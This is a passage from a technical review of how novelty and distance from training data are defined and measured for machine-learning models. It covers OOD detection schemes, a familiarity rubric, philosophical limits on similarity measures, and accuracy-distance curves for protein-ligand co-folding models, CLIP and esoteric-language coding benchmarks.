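This is a circular ripple, like the one a pebble makes in a pond, and it gives a value for every point in the plane. It is simpler than the original curve because it no longer contains an unexplained 400. However, the original formula, applied unchanged at every y, fits the observations equally well, so the only reason to choose the ripple is a preference for simple rules. Ord accepts this, and notes that interpolation and extrapolation also have infinitely many solutions until somebody adds a preference of this kind.

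A bigger problem is that a tiny change in the data can turn hyperpolation into extrapolation. If one training point moves from (2, 0) to (2, 0.001), the affine hull becomes the whole plane, and predicting the output at (2, 1) is now extrapolation. Large datasets nearly always span the whole space. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which 3,073 points can span, so by the strict definition hardly any photograph could call for hyperpolation. Ord suggests extending the definition to the curved surface on which natural data tend to lie, so that hyperpolation means leaving that surface. But real data lie only roughly on such a surface, so someone would have to decide how far from it counts as leaving, which makes hyperpolation a matter of degree again.

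The category also depends on the reference corpus. A photograph shows a single moment, so predicting what happens next is hyperpolation from the photograph. Ord notes that the models that do this have learned from many films, each showing what followed its first frame. Relative to those films, the models may only be interpolating.

In 2024, Ord suspected that generative AI lacked fundamental creativity because it was poor at hyperpolation, and mentioned the apparent absence of any new results in mathematics or science from such models. A model has since produced one, a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, but it is unclear whether this counts as hyperpolation. The model applied existing tools to an old problem, and there are no agreed coordinates for mathematical ideas that would settle whether this is a new direction or a combination of old ones.

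### Appearance and meaning

In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023) sort images by whether each one looks like the training images and whether it shows the same kind of thing.

| | Similar meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar appearance | In-distribution | Near OOD |
| Different appearance | Shifted | Far OOD |

For a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a cartoon of a cat is shifted, a photograph of a fox is near out-of-distribution (OOD), and a picture of a handwritten digit is far OOD. Researchers already used "near" and "far", but mainly to describe how hard it was for a detector to tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues object that this leaves the terms without a clear definition. They also think it is hard to define a single distance between images that captures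 both appearance and meaning, so they measure the two separately.

Their measure of meaning still depends on models. They train several networks on the same categories and check whether the networks confidently give different labels to an image. If so, the image probably belongs to none of the categories. An image that all the networks confidently mistake for a cat would count as familiar.

Both questions can have graded answers. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats deciding whether an image is out-of-distribution as a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains someone can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Benchmarks usually decide by label, so they can count an "African bush elephant" as out-of-distribution for a classifier trained on the label "African elephant". Long and colleagues instead measured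 each image's distance from the nearest training image, once in content and once in style. They divided each distance into eight levels, which makes 64 groups of images.

They then tested eight detectors on these groups. They scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Most detectors' scores rose by nearly 40 percentage points from the smallest to the largest change in content. The score of a detector based on nearest neighbors rose 6.6 points with each level of change in content but fell 2.2 points with each level of change in style. The scores of two others, GradNorm and RankFeat, hardly changed with content.

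On a second set of images, made by an image generator in more extreme styles such as paper cutouts, many detectors did better as the style became stranger. A stronger change in style made unfamiliar images slightly harder to detect in the first set and easier in the second, so no fixed way of adding content and style would predict detection in both. The same researchers found in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) that the choice of unfamiliar images affected results more than the choice of detector.

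The next table places the apple problems in all three schemes. It assumes the training set is the several dozen problems worded like Ann's, none of which uses the pairs of numbers in items 3 and 4. A single training problem wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't cover any source densely and its affine hull is one point, so every other point would be hyperpolation. For Ord's scheme, each problem becomes four numbers: how many groups there are, how many things are in each, how many someone takes away, and 1 or 0 for whether the question redefines a word. The last two numbers are 0 in every training problem. For the image scheme, difference in appearance is the distance between word counts, and two problems have the same meaning if they count as duplicates under the solution rule.

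| Item | What differs | Chollet | Ord | Appearance and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Punctuation | Local | Same point | In-distribution |
| 2 | Wording | Local | Same point | Shifted |
| 3 | Numbers | Local | Interpolation | In-distribution |
| 4 | Story and numbers | Local | Interpolation | Shifted |
| 5 | A second operation | Step toward broad | Hyperpolation | Near OOD |
| 6 | The meaning of "times" | Step toward broad | Hyperpolation | Far OOD |

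Items 5 and 6 count as more of a departure than item 3 under every scheme, but the schemes differ on items 2 and 4. The placements also depend on how one describes the problems. If a fifth number recorded the story's subject, item 4 would be hyperpolation, because no training problem is about seats. Under the meaning rule, which treats problems with different numbers as different, item 3 would be near OOD and item 4 far OOD.

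### A rubric for familiarity

All three schemes need access to the training data, or at least a good description of it. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) uses a language model to rate how familiar a question is likely to be. Its Atypicality scale is one of 18 scales for what a question demands. Others cover logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale has a rubric that describes its levels and gives examples. The table paraphrases the Atypicality rubric, which appears in full in the 2025 preprint.

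| Level | What the level means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | This exact question appears many times online or in textbooks, and its answer is well known | "What is 2 + 2?" |
| 1 | The task is very common, and this question probably appears often too | "Name the seven continents." |
| 2 | The task is moderately common, but this question differs somewhat from the usual ones | A Math Olympiad problem |
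| 3 | The task is somewhat common, but this question is rare | 5205175017521571 + 68270867426872052 |
| 4 | The task is not extremely uncommon, but this question is infrequent or takes a notably different form | A puzzle about five people who either always lie or always tell the truth |
| 5+ | The task is fundamentally different from the usual ones, or this question has hardly any close analogues | Designing 20 racing circuits in the shapes of constellations |

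GPT-4o receives the rubric and a question, reasons step by step, and gives a level from 0 to 5. It doesn't search any training data. The rating estimates how common such a question is in general, so it applies equally to every model and works even when developers keep their data secret. But it can't take into account what data a particular developer used, such as the fact that about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles appear word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

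To check the ratings, Zhou and colleagues had three people rate 50 questions on each scale and settle their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and this consensus averaged 0.86 over the 18 scales, on an index that is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for ratings that vary as much as random ones. That is good agreement by the usual standard, although two raters who always differ by one level out of six would score about 0.83.

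The Atypicality rubric combines several kinds of novelty in one number. The addition problem at level 3 is almost certainly absent from the training data, but the procedure for solving it is very familiar. One of the level 4 examples asks, in elaborate language, which part of the brain is active when people learn new words, so unusual wording alone can raise the level. Under the rubric, anything found in standard tests should also be rated below level 5. Zhou and colleagues took all their questions from existing benchmarks, so their data contain little or nothing at the top of the scale.

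The apple problems would probably all fall between levels 1 and 4, with item 6 the highest. Items 0 and 3 might well get the same level, because the rubric compares them with the internet and textbooks rather than with a particular training set.

Atypicality alone doesn't explain much about the scores. Average atypicality is 2.2 for questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and 2.4 for a set of mathematics problems, yet GPT-4o answered 98.3 percent of the SAT questions correctly and only 59.0 percent of the mathematics problems. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high SAT score to low atypicality, but a difference of 0.2 levels can hardly account for a gap of 39 percentage points.

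The full set of scales predicted performance much better. Zhou and colleagues rated 16,108 questions and ran 15 language models on them, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard its answer is to guess. The table shows how often the program assigned a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 50 percent.

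| Questions | Prediction from the scales, percent |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84 |
| New tasks | 81 |
| New benchmarks | 75 |

A Llama model finetuned to predict success from the text of the question did about as well on familiar tasks, but fell to 79 percent on new tasks and fell further on new benchmarks. These tasks and benchmarks were new to the program making the predictions, but the language models being tested may have trained on similar tasks. The figures therefore show that the scales carry over between tasks, but don't show whether the tested models generalize.

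### Why no measure of similarity is neutral

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that we learn very little from hearing that two things are similar until somebody says in what respect. The same goes for hearing that a question is dissimilar to the training data. This is a reason to doubt that these schemes disagree only because nobody has found the right measure yet.

*Similarity Field Theory* (2025) describes Goodman's example of three discs, one red and green, one green and blue, and one blue and red. Every pair of discs shares a color, but no color appears on all three. Problems in a training set can overlap in the same way. One might involve apples and multiplication, another multiplication and large numbers, and a third large numbers and apples. Each pair shares a feature, but no feature is common to all three, so it is unclear what a new problem would have to share with them to count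 as familiar.

The ugly duckling theorem shows that we can't avoid choosing a respect in which to compare two things by counting all the properties they share. By this count, the duckling in Hans Christian Andersen's story, which gives the theorem its name, resembles a swan just as much as one swan resembles another. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) attributes the proof to Watanabe and Donovan (1969).

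The theorem treats a property as the set of objects that have it, so two properties count as one if they are true of exactly the same objects. Three objects can form eight different sets. The table gives a property for each set, where the three objects are the training problem about Ann, item 2 (the paraphrase) and item 5 (in which Ann eats 2 apples).

| Property | Training problem | Item 2 | Item 5 |
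|---|---|---|---|
| Is about Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has the answer 12 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Begins with "Ann has" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has more than 11 words | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has exactly 11 words | Yes | No | No |
| Contains the word "total" | No | Yes | No |
| Requires subtraction | No | No | Yes |
| Is about seats | No | No | No |

The training problem and item 2 share two properties: they are about Ann and have the answer 12. The training problem and item 5 also share two, since they are about Ann and begin with "Ann has". Items 2 and 5 are both about Ann and have more than 11 words. Every pair is therefore equally similar by this count, and the same is true for any number of objects. As *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) explains, n objects have 2^(n−2) sets that contain a given pair, because each of the other n − 2 objects can be in the set or out of it. With three objects,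 that is 2^1 = 2.

Weighting some properties more than others breaks the tie. If having the answer 12 counts five times as much as any other property, the training problem scores 6 with item 2 and 2 with item 5. If the opening words count five times as much, the scores reverse. Every measure of novelty involves such a choice of weights. The share of unseen 2-grams, for example, gives weight to pairs of neighboring words and none to the answer.

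One objection is that most sets of objects don't correspond to any property people care about. *Semantic Measures for the Comparison of Units of Language, Concepts or Instances* (2013) argues that the philosophical worries vanish because people compare mental representations of things, which contain only some of the properties. This explains how people can judge similarity at all. But leaving a property out of a representation gives it a weight of zero, so the comparison still depends on a choice of weights, which can differ between people or programs.

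*Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* proposes a more principled choice of properties, giving more weight to those that a shorter program can specify. This rules out arbitrary lists of objects and resembles Chollet's use of program length. But it favors simple properties whether or not they matter to the task. For example, a program that counts the words in an arithmetic word problem is shorter than one that solves it, so word count would get more weight even though it has nothing to do with the arithmetic.

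### Dissimilarity and regret

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, accept that there is no neutral measure and make the weighting part of the definition. Anyone who wants to call something novel has to specify a task, the experience E against which to compare it, a dissimilarity function D that suits the task, and a threshold δ. A state of the world w′ is then novel if

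min over w in E of D(w, w′) > δ,

that is, if it is too dissimilar from everything in E. Each set of choices gives a different theory of novelty, and they note that any task has infinitely many. D can be 0 for two things that differ only in ways that don't matter to the task. It also doesn't have to be symmetric, unlike a distance in the mathematical sense. (People's judgments of similarity aren't always symmetric either. They tend to find a portrait more similar to the person than the person to the portrait.)

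Dissimilarity alone doesn't tell us whether a difference is harmful, so Boult and colleagues add a second quantity, regret:

regret = loss from the action taken − loss from the best possible action.

They demonstrate both with CartPole, a standard simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it upright. The program can observe the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not gravity, the strength of its own pushes, or a sideways force such as wind.

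One way to compare two worlds is to start both from the same observed state, take the action that would be best in one of them, and measure how far apart the resulting states are. Changing only the starting angle leaves the world the same, so the dissimilarity is 0. This method weights each hidden quantity by how much it changes what happens next.

They then took a program that played almost perfectly in the original world and ran it in altered ones. Changing the strength of the pushes and adding a sideways force both increased dissimilarity, and larger changes increased it more. But over a wide range, changing the strength of the pushes didn't affect performance. The program's predictions were wrong, but it still pushed in the right direction. The sideways force did lower performance, because the program should have been pushing against it. Boult and colleagues call a novelty with minimal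 regret "managed", and one that never shows up in the observations "imperceptible".

Keeping dissimilarity and regret separate avoids defining novelty by failure. But someone has to choose D in advance, and the researchers warn that new situations may affect a task in ways nobody anticipated. In the apple problems, a test of arithmetic could set D to 0 for item 2, while a test of reading would need a D that gives weight to its new wording.

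### Seven tests and no common order

If out-of-distribution tests differed only in how far they lie from the training data, a model that got better at one should usually get better at the others too. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* with two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. They finetuned each model on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, two datasets in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At several points during finetuning, they measured accuracy on the finetuning dataset and on seven other tests of the same task.

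Scores on all the tests tend to rise as a model learns the task, so a plain correlation between two tests would be uninformative. The researchers therefore fitted a curve f that predicts the score on each of the seven tests from the score on the original dataset, and kept what was left over:

e = score on the test − f(score on the original dataset).

They then correlated these remainders between pairs of tests. If models had a general ability to handle unfamiliar data, beyond competence at the original task, most of the correlations should be positive. They found no stable pattern. The same two tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and the correlations weren't stronger in larger models.

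The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after finetuning on SNLI, averaged over three runs. Random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| Test | OPT 30B, percent | OLMo2 32B, percent |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (original dataset) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
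| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

SciTail, which comes from science questions, is the second easiest of the seven tests for OPT and the hardest for OLMo2. OPT does no better than guessing on PAWS, where OLMo2 gets 69.6 percent. No single ordering of these tests by distance from SNLI could make accuracy fall with distance for both models.

The single scale can be defended here because OPT and OLMo2 had different pretraining data, so a test may be close to one model's data and far from the other's. Boglioni and colleagues tried to find out whether either model's pretraining data included the tests, but the results were mostly inconclusive. This defense would require measuring distance from all of a model's training data, so the distance from the finetuning set, which many studies report, wouldn't be enough. When a model does little better than guessing on a test, the correlations are also weaker evidence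 than they seem, because the remainders may be mostly noise. The study covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Scales for a fixed purpose

A scale can still be useful for one task, one reference corpus and one measure. Long and colleagues' levels of content predicted how well most detectors would do, and compound divergence predicted accuracy well on CFQ. In both cases, the researchers had fixed what counts as a difference before they compared anything. Their numbers don't carry over to other measures, so a compound divergence of 0.4 can't be compared with a distance of 0.4 between word counts.

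One item is more novel than another, whatever the weights, if it is at least as far from the training data on every proposed measure and farther on some. Item 6 of the apple problems, for example, is farther from the training problem than item 3 by unseen 2-grams, word counts and operations. Item 2 is farther than item 5 by 2-grams and word counts but closer by operations, so which is more novel depends on whether the test is about reading or arithmetic.

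## How accuracy changes with distance from the training data

Once researchers have chosen a task, a reference corpus and a measure of distance, they can sort test items by their distance from the training data and plot the accuracy at each distance as an accuracy-distance curve. Two systems with the same average score can have very different curves, and the difference matters most to people whose problems are unlike the training data.

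### Small molecules and the proteins they bind

Some of the most detailed curves of accuracy against distance from the training data come from biochemistry, where much of the data is public and every item has a release date. Most drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket on a protein. Biochemists call such a molecule a ligand, and its position and shape in the pocket its pose. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold3, take a protein's amino acid sequence and a ligand's chemical structure and predict the structure they form when bound. These models are trained on the Protein Data Bank, an archive of experimentally determined structures.

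Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, which all learned from structures released up to 30 September 2021. The researchers collected structures released after that date, discarded those with unreliable experimental data, and kept only one when several had the same ligands and nearly the same protein. The remaining 2,600 structures make up the Runs N' Poses benchmark.

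A later release date doesn't make a structure unfamiliar, since laboratories often study slight variants of the same molecule. For each test structure, the researchers therefore looked for the most similar training structure, using the formula

similarity = pocket coverage × overlap of the ligand poses.

Pocket coverage is the share of the test pocket's amino acids that line up with the pocket in the training structure. The overlap compares the space the two ligands fill and the locations of their chemical features. The similarity is the product of the two, so 90 percent coverage and an overlap of 0.5 give 0.45, or 45 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 100. A training structure therefore counts as similar only if it has a similar pose in a similar pocket.

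A prediction counts as correct if the ligand's atoms lie within 2 ångströms of their true positions, by a kind of average, and its score for the distances between the ligand's atoms and the protein's exceeds 0.8 out of 1. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter.

The success rates of all four models fell as similarity to the training data fell. The trend persisted when Škrinjar and colleagues used only the first test of correctness, and when they kept only one structure from each group of similar ones. Each model made 25 predictions per structure. Choosing the best of the 25 by comparing them with the right answer raised the success rates, but they still fell as similarity fell, so for many unfamiliar structures none of a model's 25 predictions had the correct pose.

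More training data didn't flatten the decline in accuracy with distance from the training data. Boltz-2 learned from structures released up to June 2023, over 25,000 more than Boltz-1 had. This made more of the later test structures similar to something in the training data, but at a given level of similarity Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1. An average score can't distinguish having more test structures that resemble the training data from being more accurate at a given level of similarity. Walters, in *We Still Haven't Found What We're Looking For*, describes the same decline in two later models, Pearl and a preview of OpenFold3, although Pearl was more accurate than its predecessors.

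### Results for the least similar structures

The hardest group in Runs N' Poses contains structures with a similarity below 20. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2026) tested four models on 90 ligands from this group and on FoldBench, a general test with 526 ligand poses. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | FoldBench | Least similar group of Runs N' Poses |
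|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 61.2 | 28.9 |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3 | 27.8 |
| Protenix | 62.7 | 21.1 |
| OpenDDE | 55.3 | 15.6 |

The two columns come from different tests, so the drop between them may have causes other than distance. The second column is also imprecise. AlphaFold3's 28.9 percent is 26 ligands out of 90, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Its lead over ESMFold2 is one ligand.

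Jang and colleagues also combined the internal representations of all four models, which raised OpenDDE's score on the least similar group to 24.4 percent and Protenix's to 25.6 percent. No combination did better than AlphaFold3's 28.9 percent.

Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company spun out of Google DeepMind, announced in February that its system IsoDDE had more than doubled AlphaFold3's accuracy on this group. Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine* reports 50 percent for IsoDDE and 23.3 percent for AlphaFold3. On FoldBench's ligands, the scores were 76.0 and 64.9 percent. IsoDDE therefore led by 11 points on the general test and 27 points on the least similar structures, so anyone who looked only at the general test would miss most of its progress.

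AlphaFold3 scored 23.3 percent on this group in one study and 28.9 percent in the other, presumably because the studies ran it differently or included different structures. Small differences between models therefore mean little unless the same study tested both models. The groups are defined by distance from structures released before October 2021. Isomorphic Labs describes the test structures as highly dissimilar to IsoDDE's training data, but its technical report includes little detail about the training, so outsiders can't recalculate the distances.

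### Unfamiliar structures or harder ones

Unfamiliar items may also be harder, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that unfamiliarity causes the errors. To check, Škrinjar and colleagues ran a conventional docking program, which searches for a good fit using a physical scoring formula. They gave it the protein in its exact ligand-bound shape, told it where the pocket was, and counted the best of 25 poses. Its success rate was roughly the same at every level of similarity to the training data, so fitting the ligand into a known pocket is evidently no harder for the unfamiliar structures.

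This control doesn't address whether some pockets may be harder to predict than others, which matters because a co-folding model also has to predict the pocket's shape. When the researchers gave the docking program AlphaFold3's predicted proteins instead of the true ones, its success again fell with distance, mainly because the predicted pockets were wrong in the details of their shape.

Another method used for comparison, similar to the lookup program from the apple problems, copies the ligand's pose from the most similar training structure and adjusts it slightly to avoid collisions between atoms. For test structures with high similarity, it did almost as well as AlphaFold3, especially when only the ligand's position counted. This is partly because of how the benchmark defines similarity. The score uses the correct pose of the test ligand, so a high score means that some training structure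 already contains something close to the right answer. The benchmark's scale therefore measures the novelty of the output as well as that of the input.

At the low end of similarity, the training data contain no such answer to copy, but the models still got some structures right. Škrinjar and colleagues found that these successes mainly involved ligands with more than 100 close analogues in the training data, such as cofactors, which assist many different proteins. When those ligands were excluded, accuracy declined in closer to a straight line. A structure can therefore count as very unfamiliar even when its ligand is among the most familiar.

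High similarity to the training data doesn't guarantee success either. In one example, all four models built part of a ligand as its mirror image, even though the input specified the correct form. They did this perhaps because they copied a related group in the closest training structure. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) reports a similar bias in Boltz-2, whose predictions of how molecules change shape are physically reasonable but lean toward structures near the training data.

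AlphaFold3's scores on the benchmark may be slightly too high. Reviewers of the benchmark study's 2025 preprint, *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, pointed out that AlphaFold3's developers had chosen between versions of the model using structures released from late 2021 to January 2023, and some of those structures may be in the benchmark.

### Familiar proteins and familiar molecules

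Runs N' Poses combines the protein and the ligand in one score, but a drug developer may have a well-studied protein and a new molecule, or the reverse. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* tested co-folding models on new molecules for a well-studied protein, using hundreds of ligands that bind Mac1. The models could reproduce the poses of ligands unlike those in their training data. AlphaFold3 placed the ligand's center within 2.5 ångströms of its true position for 92 percent of the ligands, compared with 80 percent for a conventional docking program. This is a much looser requirement than the one in Runs N' Poses.

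*MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) separated the two kinds of familiarity for a different task, predicting how tightly a ligand binds to a protein. It used 18,759 protein-ligand pairs from PDBbind, a collection of structures with measured binding strengths, and grouped the proteins into families with similar sequences. A protein's familiarity was the number of PDBbind structures from its family, which ranged from 1 to more than 300. Accuracy was the correlation r between predicted and measured binding strength, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship and 0 for none.

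Correlations tend to be higher when the true values are more spread out, and well-studied families have a wider range of binding strengths. Without a correction, accuracy would seem to rise with familiarity even for a model that knew nothing about the families. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues therefore included only pairs within a fixed range of binding strength when they calculated

gap = r (families with at least 301 structures) − r (families with 1 structure).

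The table shows the gap for Nesso-1, a 2026 co-folding model that predicts binding strength, and for four simpler methods on the same 2,147 pairs.

| Method | How it works | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nesso-1 | Co-folding model | +0.45 |
| smina | Hand-designed scoring formula | +0.13 |
| gnina | Neural network that scores poses | +0.07 |
| Ligand lookup | Uses the most similar ligands from other families | −0.04 |
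| Random forest | Uses chemical fragments and the protein's composition, trained on other families | −0.08 |

Nesso-1's correlation rose from about 0.1 for the least familiar protein families to about 0.5 for the most familiar, but it didn't rise with the ligand's similarity to other ligands in the collection. If the researchers had measured distance by the ligand alone, they would have found a flat curve and might have concluded that Nesso-1 generalizes well.

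Škrinjar and colleagues tested where a ligand sits rather than how tightly it binds, so their results don't contradict the findings about Nesso-1, though they seem to suggest the opposite. Even at similarities of 30 to 40, the proteins in their benchmark shared more than 60 percent of their sequence with the closest training protein on average, and the models usually found the right pocket. They attribute the errors mostly to new ligand poses in familiar pockets. A claim that co-folding models fail on new proteins or new poses is therefore incomplete without the task and the measure of distance.

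Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also trained a random forest on the proteins alone, with no information about the ligands. On a random split it reached a correlation of about 0.64, even though binding strength depends on the ligand. When they held out whole families, the correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.33. The forest had mostly learned which binding strengths are typical of each family, which helps on a random split because the test set contains families seen in training.

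On families with five or fewer structures, the random forest that used both protein and ligand even did better than Nesso-1, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.32. On 643 compounds recently tested against one viral protein, molecular weight alone had a rank correlation of 0.47 with binding strength. Nesso-1 and Boltz-2, both large neural networks, reached 0.49 and 0.40. This is only one protein, but it is surprising that neither model did much better than a sum of atomic weights.

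The familiarity count is still an indirect measure. Scientists study some families more because they are medically important or easy to crystallize, and predictions for those families might be easier for reasons unrelated to training. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues concede that their design can't separate memorization from such differences. All the test structures also date from 2019 or earlier, so a model may well have trained on the same structure it was tested on, even when that structure is the only one in its family. "Unfamiliar" in this study therefore means rare in the public record, not necessarily absent from the training data.

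They also removed much of the disadvantage without retraining anything. Co-folding models can take related protein sequences from other organisms as an additional input, which contains clues about the protein's shape. The researchers had Boltz-2 predict poses for 50 proteins from single-structure families and 50 from well-studied ones. Without the related sequences, it succeeded on 2 percent of the first group and 66 percent of the second. With them, its success rate rose to 46 percent on the first group and stayed at 66 percent on the second. Most of the gap had come from missing information about the protein, which the model could use once it was provided.

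Some of the remaining 20 points may be due to the first group being harder. Given the true protein structures, the docking formula smina, which had learned nothing from these families during the experiment, succeeded on 62 percent of the first group and 86 percent of the second. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues warn against subtracting this 24-point gap from Boltz-2's, since Boltz-2 also has to predict the protein. In Runs N' Poses, by contrast, conventional docking did about equally well at every distance. Whether difficulty rises with distance therefore depends on how distance is measured, so researchers have to check it for each measure.

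### Similar images and whole styles

Researchers can also keep the test fixed and remove training data, instead of sorting the test items by distance. Two studies did this with CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images to match pictures with captions. CLIP became known for recognizing objects in sketches, paintings and other unusual images, where models trained on ImageNet's photographs did badly. One possible explanation was that the web already contains pictures much like those in the tests.

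In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed the web training images most similar to the test images, as measured by embeddings, until the closest remaining ones were no more similar to the test images than ImageNet's photographs are. They then retrained CLIP on the remaining images. It did worse on some tests, but its overall performance stayed high, so a few very similar training images couldn't have been the main reason for its success.

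Some of the same researchers then removed entire styles from the training data in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They sorted web images into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP on only one of the two kinds. This time, performance on the missing kind fell sharply. They concluded that much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from having seen those styles in training.

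The two results are compatible because the studies changed different things. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 sketches, 20 of which closely resemble a test sketch of a dog. Each row of this invented example describes the training set after some sketches are removed.

| Removed | Distance to the nearest training image | Sketches left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 10,000 |
| The 20 most similar sketches | 0.20 | 9,980 |
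| All sketches | 0.22 | 0 |

In the last row, the nearest image is a photograph of a similar dog. The second and third training sets are almost equally far from the test image when measured by distance to the nearest neighbor. But the second still has thousands of sketches from which a model can learn how a few lines represent an animal, while the third has none. The nearest neighbor indicates whether the model could have copied an answer, but whether it could have learned to interpret such images depends on how well the training set covers the style.

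Removing near-duplicates from the training data is therefore a good test of memorization but a poor test of whether a model can handle a new kind of input. Removing a style takes away far more images, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on an equally large random sample.

### Programming languages that hardly anyone uses

Researchers can't search most language models' training data or remove parts of it, so they look for tasks that are probably rare in it. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses esoteric programming languages, which people invented as jokes or puzzles. One has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, and another uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. These languages can express the same calculations as Python, but far less public code is written in them. Language models that did well on ordinary programming tests solved few of the benchmark's problems.

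Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the gap, because these languages are hard by design. In Python, "3 * 4" multiplies two numbers. In the language with eight commands, the only arithmetic commands change a number by one, so the programmer has to build multiplication out of loops inside loops. This makes programs longer, which leaves more room for mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time and the steps are independent, a 10-step program is correct 90 percent of the time and a 200-step program 13 percent of the time, even when the model knows both languages equally well.

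A cleaner test would keep the difficulty fixed, for example by giving Python's commands new names and explaining them in the question. The shift ciphers come closer to this, and GPT-4o still did worse on English texts when the shift was rare. Unfamiliarity therefore plausibly accounts for part of the gap on esoteric languages, but the benchmark doesn't show how much.

The benchmark's first scores also come from models that are no longer the best. AI systems have become much better at long programming tasks during 2026, so those scores aren't evidence of what the leading models can't do now. If newer models solve the problems, we still won't know what caused the original gap, because those models may have become more accurate over long programs or may have trained on more code in these languages.

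### Reading an accuracy-distance curve

The slope shows how much accuracy changes with distance, and so how far an average score can mislead. Suppose a model gets 75 percent of structures right when their similarity to the training data is above 50, and 25 percent otherwise. On PoseBusters, an older benchmark on which Škrinjar and colleagues put 87 percent of the structures above 50, it would score

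0.87 × 75 + 0.13 × 25 = 68.5 percent.

The same model would score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar proteins. Somebody who works only on unfamiliar proteins should expect it to score 25 percent.

Such users aren't rare. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) notes that PDBbind has only 18 highly similar pockets for KEAP1, an important target in cancer research. For APOE4, a major genetic risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, PDBbind has two complexes with nearly identical ligands.

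Slopes, like the distances themselves, can't be compared across measures. A slope can also depend on what the test leaves out. The curve for Runs N' Poses became steeper at the far end when Škrinjar and colleagues removed the very common ligands.

The floor, the level at which the curve bottoms out, should be compared with what a simple method achieves. For a choice between two suspects, 50 percent is chance, but a random guess at a ligand's pose would almost never be right, so even 16 percent on the least similar structures is well above chance. For binding strength, a correlation of 0.47 is unimpressive because molecular weight predicts it just as well. Once a model reaches the floor, the curve can no longer show the effect of distance. If a model scores zero on both moderately and extremely unfamiliar items, the second kind may still be much harder for it.

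The number of items matters because unfamiliar ones are usually scarce. The version of *Runs N' Poses* on Polaris, which leaves out the most common ligands, has 2,073 structures. The last column of the table gives the 95 percent margin of error for a model that gets half of the items in a group right.

| Similarity to the training data | Structures | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
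| 0–20 | 76 | 11 |
| 20–30 | 106 | 10 |
| 30–40 | 149 | 8 |
| 40–50 | 272 | 6 |
| 50–60 | 301 | 6 |
| 60–70 | 364 | 5 |
| 70–80 | 328 | 5 |
| 80–100 | 477 | 4 |

The results are least certain for structures unlike anything in the archive, which are the ones people most want to know about. This uncertainty increases as the archive grows, because fewer new structures are this different. Škrinjar and colleagues found markedly fewer difficult cases when they moved the cut-off from 2021 to 2023.

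To test whether tasks get harder with distance from the training data, researchers can run a second method that couldn't have benefited from that data, as both protein studies did. If the second method's accuracy also falls with distance, part of the learned system's decline probably reflects difficulty. If it stays level, unfamiliarity becomes a better explanation, provided both methods face the same task. The materials studies offer another check, since some supposedly unfamiliar groups turned out to be easier than familiar ones.

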